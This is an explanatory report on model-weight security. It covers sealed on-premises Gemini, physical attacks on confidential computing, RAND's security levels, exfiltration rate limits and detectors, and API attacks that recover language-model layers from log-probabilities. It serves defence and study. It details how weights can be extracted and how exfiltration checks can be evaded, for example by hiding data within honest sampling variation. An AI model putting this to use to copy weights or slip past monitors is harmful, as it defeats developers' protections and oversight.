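Attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software is safe. If the approved image included a function for exporting weights, or an accidental flaw, the hash would still match and the developer would still send the key. In ModeLeak, Unit 42's researchers took control of a Google server by deploying an altered model. If someone altered a measured image before startup, the hash would change and the developer would withhold the key. But if an attacker took control through a bug after startup, the original hash would remain valid.

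### Gemini in the customer's own building

Google blocks exports of most tuned language models from Vertex AI, but it will install Gemini on a customer's premises through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs its cloud services outside Google's data centres. The customers are mainly governments and regulated companies whose data must not leave their buildings. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that defence and intelligence users can search local text, audio and video with Gemini.

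Those users have the air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks. Google made Gemini generally available on it in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Sambi (2026), a Google vice-president, describes it as running on hardware that Google supplies. Dave Driggers, chief executive of the cloud company Cirrascale, says in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* that under a newer arrangement with Google, either Cirrascale or the customer owns the machine, which holds the full Gemini model.

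Google has published more detail about a connected version, which entered public preview in September 2025. The customer buys a Dell server with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA GPUs, in a Google-certified configuration, and gives Google the machine's identification details. A Google technician then visits to install the software. Google Cloud lists only one model for this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It runs in confidential virtual machines, which Google checks by remote attestation using Intel's system.

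The server also has to stay connected to Google over the internet after installation. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until it returns, so a stolen server would soon stop answering queries. Google can presumably stop a customer's copy in the same way. An air-gapped server can't maintain this connection, so Google has to protect that version by other means.

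The customer owns and maintains the hardware, while Google manages the software. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the virtual machines offer two functions on the local network, one that sends a prompt to a model and one that lists the available models. The customer has only black-box access to the weights, even though they are in its own building.

The sealing also protects the customer. According to NVIDIA, as reported by the payments news site The Paypers, the technology guards prompts and fine-tuning data as well as the owner's model. A bank or ministry can therefore use Gemini without letting Google read its questions, while Google keeps the model's weights hidden from the customer.

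A verifier gains less from a sealed copy than from an open one because a sealed copy gives only black-box access. The verifier can still keep their prompts on their own premises, and attestation could in principle prove which model is answering. Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API* permits customers to use the preview for evaluation and testing but forbids them to disclose the model's output to a third party, so an auditor who found a dangerous answer could not publish it.

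### Attacks on the hardware

A sealed copy is only as secure as the chips that protect it, and the customer has physical access to those chips. In October 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker fits a small device between a server's processor and its memory. The memory is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an attacker can learn a lot by watching for repeats.

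TEE.fail worked on DDR5, the type of memory in Google's certified server, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. It recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation statements. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false statement that an ordinary computer is a sealed one. A developer who believed the statement would send the key that decrypts the weights to a machine whose owner can read everything in memory.

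Intel and its competitor AMD replied that their protections are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. This is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where an attacker would have to get past guards and open a server unnoticed. It is much less reassuring when the customer might be the thief, because the server is in the customer's own building and nobody from Google needs to be there.

None of the three was an attack on Gemini itself, and Google has further defences. It knows which machines it has approved, so it could reject a statement from any other machine. Intel can also revoke the certificate of a processor whose signing key has leaked. But revocation only helps if somebody discovers the leak before the attacker obtains the weights, because a copy that has left the sealed machine will run without a certificate.

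## Keeping weights behind an interface that cannot copy them: RAND's proposal and limits on outgoing data

Google lets customers run Gemini without letting them read its weights. A developer can restrict its own staff and servers in the same way. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) argued that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted access to its files, so a company can give its staff an interface that lets them do their jobs but not copy the model.

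The RAND team, led by Sella Nevo, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. The team focused on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and few jobs require reading them.

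### What staff need from the weights

A server answers a customer by running the model and returning text. A researcher who fine-tunes the model also has to measure its errors and adjust the weights, but the machine can do all of this without showing anyone the weights. RAND calls interfaces that allow this kind of work *copy-resistant*.

An interface without a `copy` function can still let someone copy the weights. If a function returns one weight at a time, a program can call it for every weight and save the results. RAND also warns against letting researchers run the model with any scoring formula they like, because an engineer could easily use the scores to extract the weights. The security team therefore has to consider what someone could learn by calling each function millions of times.

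### The five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. Each level adds to the rules of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Main rules for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights and log who opens them |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keep the weights on servers and track every copy |
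| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Store the weights in a few central places, behind copy-resistant interfaces |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Use separate hardware that physically limits outgoing data, and confidential computing |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Use an isolated network or a purpose-built hardware module |

At Level 1, the company mostly trusts employees to keep sensitive files on its own systems. At Level 2, nobody may keep weights on a laptop, and a key management system holds the decryption keys. Researchers may still copy the weights to another server for an experiment, but the company has to protect that copy as well as the original. It must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them. Otherwise a thief could steal a forgotten copy instead of the well-guarded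 original.

Level 2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that stage. At Level 3, employees can no longer make extra copies on their own, and even authorised users can't read the weights directly. RAND suggests three kinds of interface:

- *Reviewed functions.* The security team approves a small set of requests. The public service accepts text and returns tokens or logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens). Trusted researchers get further functions that let them fine-tune the model.
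- *A server with a slow exit.* Researchers can run any code they like beside the weights, but the server sends out very little data, for example 400 kilobytes an hour.
- *An isolated room.* Engineers can do anything with the weights on computers that have no outside connection, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

RAND would allow 100 people to use the slow-exit server and 50 to use the isolated room. It would let 20 people make full copies, since a company still needs `copy` to open a data centre or add servers. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, would have to approve each request and set the number of copies in advance.

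These rules would disrupt a lot of ordinary research. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives its users the full weights, so it doesn't qualify under any of the three options.

At Level 4, RAND no longer relies on software to enforce the most important rules. The weights sit in a protected setup, which may be one machine or a whole data centre. Limited-bandwidth cables or similar hardware cap the total data leaving it each year at perhaps 5% of the size of the weights. Simple chips that can't run arbitrary code handle requests from outside. RAND also calls for confidential computing, which Google uses on its connected Gemini servers, and says the approved program must be unable to output anything except the model's response.

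Level 5 offers two ways to store weights. One is a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave it each month, and several people must approve every transfer. The other is a new kind of hardware security module. Banks and internet authorities already use hardware security modules to hold cryptographic keys, which the device uses on request but never releases. RAND's version would hold an entire model in a tamperproof case. It would answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would have no way to output the weights.

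This module would be the strictest query-only interface in RAND's scheme, because even its owner could not read the weights. But a provider needs many copies of a model to serve the public, and RAND left open whether one module should be able to copy its weights to another. It also didn't settle how modules would work together during training, or how to stop users from inferring the weights from fine-tuning results. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind and said in 2024 that no company could yet reach Level 5.

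### How many people need access

Some of the experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it drastically cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks.

Nevo made the case for small numbers in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure of each one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the model is

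0.98^50 ≈ 0.36,

so the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. With 20 such employees it is about one-third, and with 100 it is 87%. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could name 50 people who deserved even that much trust, given that the weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that someone might bribe or threaten the staff.

The result depends heavily on the 98% figure. If the company could be 99.9% sure of each person, the chance of a leak among 50 people would fall to about 5%. The calculation also assumes that everyone with access can take the whole model. RAND's interfaces are meant to prevent that. A dishonest researcher on the slow-exit server, for example, can leak only what the server lets out. A company can therefore let more people work with the model without trusting each of them with all of it.

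### How long it takes to move a terabyte

RAND noted in 2024 that some leading models already took up a terabyte or more. A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so a thief who successfully called `copy` could download a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds over a network link that carries 100 gigabits per second.

Now suppose the thief controls the software that serves the model but can send data out only in answers to customers. If the model has about 65,000 tokens to choose from, each token can carry at most 16 bits, or two bytes. The thief would need 500 billion tokens to send the whole model. One stream of text at 100 tokens per second would take 5 billion seconds, or about 158 years.

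RAND was less optimistic. It estimated that stealing the weights would take "months" at a limit of 100 tokens per second, but it did not show its calculation. At two bytes per token, a thief could send only about 3 gigabytes in six months. RAND's estimate would make more sense if each token came with extra data, such as logits.

The same arithmetic gives the time that each of RAND's limits would add:

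| Route out | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|
| `copy` over a 100-gigabit link | 80 seconds |
| 10,000 text streams, two bytes per token | 5.8 days |
| Level 5 isolated network, 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months |
| Level 4 hardware cap, 5% a year | 20 years |
| One text stream, two bytes per token | 158 years |
| Level 3 slow-exit server, 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years |

The 158 years shouldn't be much comfort, because a popular service produces thousands of answers at once. As the second row shows, a thief who controlled 10,000 streams could finish in under a week. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that providers often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. They imagine 10,000 compromised servers each leaking one ten-thousandth of the weights, which they could finish before anyone had time to intervene.

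Answers that carried two bytes per token would be gibberish, and customers would complain. Readable text can hide much less data per token. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested hidden messages that carried between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token. At the higher rate, the 10,000 streams would need about 17 months.

But the thief may not need the full terabyte. A model often still works well when each weight is stored in only 4 bits, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that what a thief needs is at most a tenth the size of the file, which would cut the 17 months to about seven weeks.

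RAND's allowances look less strict by this measure. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher on the slow-exit server, with a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take a tenth of a one-terabyte model, but someone who had broken into all 50 accounts could do it in two months. The Level 5 network allows the same total of 50 gigabytes a month, but several people have to approve each transfer, so its safety depends more on their judgement than on the limit.

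The experts disagreed sharply about limits of this kind. Some called them incredibly useful and thought they would hinder legitimate work very little, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. Both sides may have been right about different machines. For a one-terabyte model, the Level 4 cap allows 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes per second. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so the protected setup could serve about four streams at 100 tokens per second. That may be plenty for a research machine that mostly reports test scores, but it is far too little for a public service. The provider could spread customers over thousands of protected setups, each with its own cap, but a thief who broke into the software they all share could combine their allowances.

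### Limits in use since 2025

Anthropic began limiting outgoing data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures aimed at non-state attackers. These included requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and allowing only approved programs to run on staff computers.

Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and gave no figure for them in its announcement. Its systems monitor traffic leaving the places that hold the weights and can block anything unusual. The company expects to lower the limits until it would be very difficult for a thief who has already broken in to remove a model before anyone noticed. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

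By 2026, security at the leading AI companies was roughly at RAND's Level 3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which should be enough to disrupt criminals and insiders but not states. The commentary also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. A copy-resistant interface would not have kept the group out, because it stops users from copying a model but does not control who can use it.

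Anthropic has since recommended a higher standard for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, Anthropic wants developers to protect their models against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's Level 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates its recommendations for the industry from the company's own plans, so the recommendation doesn't mean that Anthropic has reached Level 4. Its own plans appear in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists preventing model theft among the areas where the company needs to improve quickly.

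### Checking answers by recomputing them

A public service has to send out text, so its provider can't close that route completely. It can, however, check whether the text really came from the model. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, designed a system that does this in three steps:

1. The server that deals with customers records each prompt and answer, along with the seed, a number that determines the sampling program's random choices.
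2. An isolated server picks some of these records at random and runs a trusted copy of the model on them with the same seed.
3. It compares each token the customer received with the token the model should have produced. The security team investigates large differences.

The trusted model is a reference copy that the provider uses here to check its own machines. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the model can process a finished text in one pass instead of producing it token by token.

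An honest server's output won't always match the reference copy's, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the server picks. In the researchers' experiments, more than one choice was possible for only about 2% of tokens.

A thief who wants to avoid detection has to hide data within this small amount of honest variation. If the checker would accept any of *A* tokens at some position, the thief's choice there can carry at most log₂ *A* bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. If two tokens were acceptable at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, the thief could send an average of at most 0.02 bits per token, compared with 16 bits without a checker.

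This bound holds no matter how the thief hides the data. Rinberg and colleagues measured it on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, their check cut the information a thief could send to less than 0.5% of the original amount, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. If a service sent out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

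The provider can check a random sample of answers instead of every one. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The check would also detect accidental faults, so it might have helped Anthropic with the server errors that took it weeks to diagnose in 2025.

The guarantee holds only if the thief cannot control the checking server, alter the records, predict which answers the server will check or influence the seeds. These assumptions are demanding, since a thief who has broken into one part of a company may well have reached others. Rinberg and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the checking server almost entirely disconnected. Their system does not protect against a stolen disk or a bribed employee with permission to copy. It also only detects hidden data,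 so somebody still has to act on the alarm.

### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues gave each token a suspicion score but left providers to decide how to combine the scores. Honest servers produce odd tokens too, and many of them over a long enough period, so the rule for combining scores matters. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest policy, raising an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classed as dangerous. Across four models, the policy raised false alarms on at least 98% of honest runs of 250 answers. It also missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed.

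Their alternative works like a gambler betting that the server is dishonest. The gambler starts with one dollar, and after each answer the checker multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the server is honest, the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 200 dollars is then at most 1 in 200, however long the game lasts. The checker raises the alarm at 200 dollars. The chance that *q* is too low adds at most another 0.5%, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, provided that honest traffic stays similar to the traffic used to set *q*.

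In practice, the checker runs seven of these bets at once, with different definitions of a suspicious mismatch, and averages the results. In tests on the same four models, it always caught the thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm.

A thief who knew the seed could hide much better, but only by sending less data. The checker caught every such attack with Qwen3-32B at about 0.026 bits per token. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest answers vary more, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, 10,000 streams would need about eight years to send a terabyte.

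Eight years is probably too long for a thief who wants a current model, but the same rate is fast enough to steal a small secret such as an encryption key. RAND's Level 2 requires companies to encrypt stored weights with 256-bit keys. At 0.03 bits per token, a single stream could leak one of those keys in about a minute and a half, and anyone who already had the encrypted files could then decrypt them.

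## Recovering weights from output probabilities: the attack on OpenAI's and Google's APIs

If a service returns exact numbers with its answers, a paying customer can sometimes calculate the model's weights from them without breaking into a server. A few dozen ordinary queries are enough to recover all the weights of the simplest models, while researchers have recovered one layer of large language models.

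### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked the prediction services that cloud companies sold at the time. Many of these used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. With *d* inputs x₁ to x_d, weights w₁ to w_d and a constant *b*, the probability is

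p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b)).

Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b.

The customer chooses the inputs and the service returns *p*, so the only unknowns are the *d* weights and *b*. Each query gives one linear equation, so *d* + 1 queries are just enough to solve for all of them, provided no equation follows from the others. One easy choice is to set every input to 0, which gives *b*, and then set one input at a time to 1, which gives that input's weight plus *b*. Suppose a model with a single input returns 0.5 for x = 0 and 0.881 for x = 1. Then *b* is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the weight plus *b* is ln(0.881/0.119) ≈ 2, so the weight is about 2.

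The models that Tramèr and colleagues tested took 41 queries on average and 113 at most to copy, which would have cost less than 10 cents on Google's service. The price depends on the number of input features, not the amount of training data, so a customer could copy a model for pennies even if its owner had trained it on millions of records. The researchers also attacked models on Amazon's live service, which they had trained themselves as stand-ins for a victim's. Copying one took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Amazon didn't let customers download models from that service, but the researchers could still copy them through queries.

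Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations are not linear, so an attacker has to approach the solution by trial and error. Even so, 11,125 queries to a small network with 2,225 unknowns produced a copy that agreed with it on more than 99.9% of inputs. The obvious defence is to return only the predicted category, without the probability. Attacks then needed up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

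### The last layer of a language model

A large language model has billions of weights and many non-linear steps between the prompt and the answer, so nobody can solve for all the weights this way. But the final step is linear, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes a way to recover the weights of that step alone.

Just before it scores the next token, the network has reduced the text so far to a list of *d* numbers, called the hidden vector, *h*. The number *d* is the model's width. The last layer is a matrix, *W*, with one row of *d* weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives the logits, one per token:

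z = Wh.

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. LLaMA, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while its largest version has a width of 8,192. That version computes all 32,000 logits from 8,192 numbers, so the logits can't vary independently.

In a toy model with three tokens and a width of 2, let the rows of *W* be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A hidden vector (a, b) then produces the logits (a, b, a + b), so the third logit is always the sum of the other two. An attacker who knows nothing about the model sends two prompts and receives the logits (2, 1, 3) and (0, 3, 3). A third prompt returns (4, −1, 3), which is twice the first answer minus the second. Every further answer will also be a combination of the first two. The rank is the largest number of answers where none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, which reveals the model's width.

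The same two answers also reveal most of what there is to know about *W*. Written side by side, they form a table:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Token 3 | 3 | 3 |

The third row is still the sum of the other two, although these are not the true rows of *W*. In general, *d* such answers form the matrix *WG*, where *G* is a *d*-by-*d* matrix made of the hidden vectors, which the attacker can't see. More prompts would not reveal *G*. A model whose last layer was *WG*, and whose earlier layers produced G⁻¹h instead of *h*, would return exactly the same logits, because WG × G⁻¹h = Wh.

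Computers round their results, so the answers are never exact combinations of earlier ones. The attacker therefore measures how much each extra dimension adds to the collected answers and looks for a sudden drop. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models whose widths they knew, and for five of them the result was correct to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757, although the official width is 768. They then inspected the model and found that it effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

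### How logit bias exposed the missing scores

No commercial service that the team knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, and only for the five likeliest tokens. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the log-probability of token *i* is

log p_i = z_i − log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_V).

The second term is the same for every token, so subtracting one log-probability from another cancels it and leaves the difference between two logits, which is all the attack needs. But the attacker still had no log-probabilities for the tens of thousands of tokens outside the top five.

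An option called logit bias supplied them. It lets the customer add a chosen number to the logits of particular tokens. OpenAI accepts values from −100, which usually blocks a token, to 100, which makes the model choose it almost exclusively. Developers use it to ban unwanted words or limit an answer to a fixed set of choices.

An attacker could use it to lift four unlikely tokens into the top five, beside the model's own favourite. If *B* is the bias and *R* is the favourite, then for each lifted token *i*

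z_i − z_R = log p_i − log p_R − B.

Suppose the bias is 20, and the API returns a log-probability of −0.01 for the lifted token and −5.01 for the favourite. The lifted token's logit is 5 above the favourite's with the bias, so it would be 15 below without it. The attacker can measure every token in the vocabulary this way by repeating the query with four new tokens each time. For 100,000 tokens that takes 25,000 queries per prompt, and the attacker needs at least *d* prompts. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, because logits for slightly more than *d* tokens are enough.

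### What the attack recovered

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try this on five of its models in early 2024. The costs are for queries at OpenAI's prices:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, instruct version | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
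| GPT-3.5-turbo, chat version | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right. The team recovered the complete last layers of Ada and Babbage for under $20. After they aligned each recovered layer with the real one to account for the unknown matrix *G*, the two were almost identical. They chose not to extract the last layers of the other three models. In their summary, Carlini and colleagues estimate that extracting GPT-3.5-turbo's last layer would cost under $2,000, which fits the instruct version but not the chat version. OpenAI asked them not to publish GPT-3.5-turbo's width, and they deleted the data afterwards.

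Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same leak independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, and did publish an estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's width. Their measurements suggested a width between 4,600 and 4,650. Because faulty answers can only raise that figure, and developers usually choose powers of two, they guessed the true width was 4,096. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion weights, so they thought GPT-3.5-turbo probably used about as many for each token. It could have had many more in total, because some models use only part of their network at a time.

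The attack recovers only the last layer, which holds a smaller share of the weights in larger models, the ones most worth stealing. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, that layer has 32,000 × 8,192 ≈ 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The share is just under 2% in the 7-billion version and more than a third in Pythia-70M, a tiny research model.

The attack recovered nothing from the earlier layers, which do most of the model's computation. It depends on the last step being linear, and a single non-linear step stops it from reaching the layer before. It recovered even the last layer only up to the matrix *G*. Large services often store each weight in just 4 or 8 bits, which could in principle identify *G*, because only the correct *G* would give every weight a permitted value. But searching for it is a kind of problem that is very hard in general. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate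 practical use for the stolen layer. They thought it mattered mainly because it was the first precise information anyone had taken from a deployed language model of this type, and because a later attack might build on it.

### What the providers changed

According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on ChatGPT's API. In December they warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable and waited the customary 90 days. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so it did not need to change its API.

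Both companies made it harder to use logit bias and log-probabilities together. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer worked out that the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities. The developer had been using the bias to get probabilities for a chosen set of tokens, and could no longer do so. In another thread, *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a user explained that the old log-probabilities had allowed researchers to work out a model's parameters.

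After the change, the attack was still possible but took more queries. If a service accepts biases but returns only the chosen token, an attacker can raise a token's bias until that token is chosen. The bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one. The best version of this method that Carlini and colleagues tested took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as their attack with log-probabilities.

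Google has since gone further. In the developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked why the log-probabilities were missing and was told that Google intentionally no longer returns them for any Gemini 3 model. The change also hurts verifiers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* had shown that anyone could use log-probabilities to monitor a service cheaply for changes to its model.

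Removing log-probabilities does not stop every leak through logit bias. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, studied services that return only the chosen token. With exact arithmetic, an attacker could learn the differences between logits but not their actual values, because adding 5 to every logit would never change which token was chosen. But computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and the gaps between storable numbers are wider for large numbers than for small ones. Adding the same bias can therefore give a differently rounded result when all the logits are higher, and this sometimes changes the chosen token, which gives the attacker information about the actual values.

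Chen and Gong could recover two logits exactly from such changes with at most 52 queries, if the attacker knew roughly what range the logits were in and the service always calculated in the same way. They used this method to recover the last layer (512 tokens by 64 dimensions) of a small model, again up to an unknown matrix. They also tested a simple fix in which the service subtracts the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. In their experiments, this removed the leak without changing which tokens were chosen.

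### Inferring the number format

Log-probabilities can also reveal the numerical precision of a model's logits. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format with one API call. A 32-bit format can represent billions of values, but a 16-bit format can represent at most 65,536, so its logits fall on a fairly coarse grid.

The log-probabilities don't fall on that grid, because the service has subtracted the same constant from every logit. But an outsider can look for a constant that would put them all back on it. Suppose a format allowed only multiples of 0.5, and the service returned −0.7, −1.2 and −2.7. Adding 0.2 to each gives −0.5, −1.0 and −2.5, all of which the format allows. If the second value were −1.33, no constant would work, and the outsider could rule out that format. With 20 log-probabilities, an accidental fit to a 16-bit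 format is extremely unlikely.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format called BF16. This is of little use to a thief, but it might help a customer detect when a provider quietly moves to a less precise format to save money. However, the test covers only the logits, and the provider could store the rest of the model in a different format. Adding a little random noise to the log-probabilities would also defeat the test.

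### Recovering small networks exactly

Other researchers try to recover every layer of a network, so far only with much smaller networks. Most of these attacks target networks built from ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As an attacker gradually changes an input, the network's output follows a straight line that bends wherever a unit switches on or off.

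A unit might compute max(0, 2x − 4), and the next layer might multiply its output by 3. The result stays at zero until x = 2 and then rises by 6 each time x increases by 1. An attacker who finds the bend learns where the unit switches on and that its two weights multiply to 6. They can't tell 3 × max(0, 2x − 4) from 6 × max(0, x − 2), but this doesn't matter because the two always give the same output.

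A bend is harder to interpret when many units are active at once. The expressions max(0, x − 2) and max(0, 2 − x) both bend at x = 2, and the slope changes by the same amount in each, so the attacker also has to find out on which side the unit is switched on. This step, called sign recovery, used to take exponential time, meaning the work multiplied with each extra unit.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) traces the modern attacks to a 2020 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov. Later researchers found polynomial-time methods for sign recovery, whose running time grows far more slowly than that of exponential-time methods. They also recovered deeper networks and, in 2026, convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Some attacks now work when the service returns only a label such as "dog" or "car". The first such attack, in 2024,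 took exponential time, but a 2025 attack took polynomial time.

The faster attack can become slow on deeper networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points to units that are almost always switched on. These units rarely produce a bend, but ignoring even one leaves an error in the copy. Finding an input that switches such a unit off becomes exponentially harder the deeper it sits in the network. *Normal Alignment* (2026) has since described an exact polynomial-time method for recovering all the signs from labels alone, though this doesn't necessarily help with a unit that never seems to switch.

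Other weights may stay hidden however many queries the attacker sends. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that more queries could have found some of the weights its attack missed, but that others were "unreachable", and collecting more bends did not reduce their number. In August 2026, label-only extraction was still an open problem for convolutional networks that use max pooling, a common way of shrinking an image between layers.

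Attackers have saved some computing time. Earlier attacks refined each recovered weight to about 15 decimal places, which took about 35 seconds per unit in one small layer. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* found this refinement unnecessary because less precise values worked just as well for sign recovery.

Work on transformers, the design behind today's language models, is at an earlier stage. A transformer's main components are attention, which combines information from different parts of the text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses how to recover attention weights in a simplified setting, with no immediate consequences for real services. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends the analysis from one attention unit to several in parallel. For a single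 unit with inputs of *d* numbers, the number of queries grows with d².

*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) describes an attack that recovers much of a feed-forward block and produces a close working replacement for it. But the attacker has to put raw numbers into the block and read raw numbers out. A customer of a language-model API can do neither, because the API accepts tokens and most of the network lies between the customer and any one block. Carlini and colleagues listed further obstacles for the older attacks, including the size of production models and the limited precision of their outputs. For now, a thief who wants a working copy of a language model would do better to train an imitation on the model's answers.

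### Signatures that identify a model

The link between a model's last layer and its logits can also be used to tell models apart. In the toy model, the third logit was always the sum of the other two. A model with a different last layer would follow a different rule, such as the third logit always being the first minus the second. The logits (2, 1, 3) could come from the toy model but not from this one, whose third logit would have to be 1. Real models have widths in the hundreds or thousands, so an output from one is very unlikely to fit another by accident.

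Finlayson and colleagues call the set of outputs that a model can produce its image. They took an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M and compared it with the images of other checkpoints and of similar models. The output fell only within the image of the checkpoint that produced it. The test doesn't require the prompt, and an outsider can map the image through the API without the weights.

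A customer can also use the image to tell what a provider has changed. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the image doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the image changes too, the provider has altered the last layer, most likely by fine-tuning the whole model. A customer could also use the image to catch a company selling access to someone else's open model under its own name, although the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly.

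Finlayson and colleagues preferred to treat the leak as a feature. They argued that knowing a model's width would not let a competitor rebuild it, and that customers who could detect changes would have more reason to trust the provider. That is a reasonable judgement about the attacks known in 2024. OpenAI and Google evidently reached a different one, since each restricted the feature within weeks of the other.

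There is also a technical weakness. Anyone who has mapped a model's image can invent new outputs that fit it, so a dishonest provider could adjust a cheap model's outputs to look like an expensive one's. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) proposed a stricter test in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length just before the last layer. If the toy model did this, a² + b² would always equal 1. The possible logits would then form an ellipse that includes (0.6, 0.8, 1.4), while (2, 1, 3) would fall well outside it.

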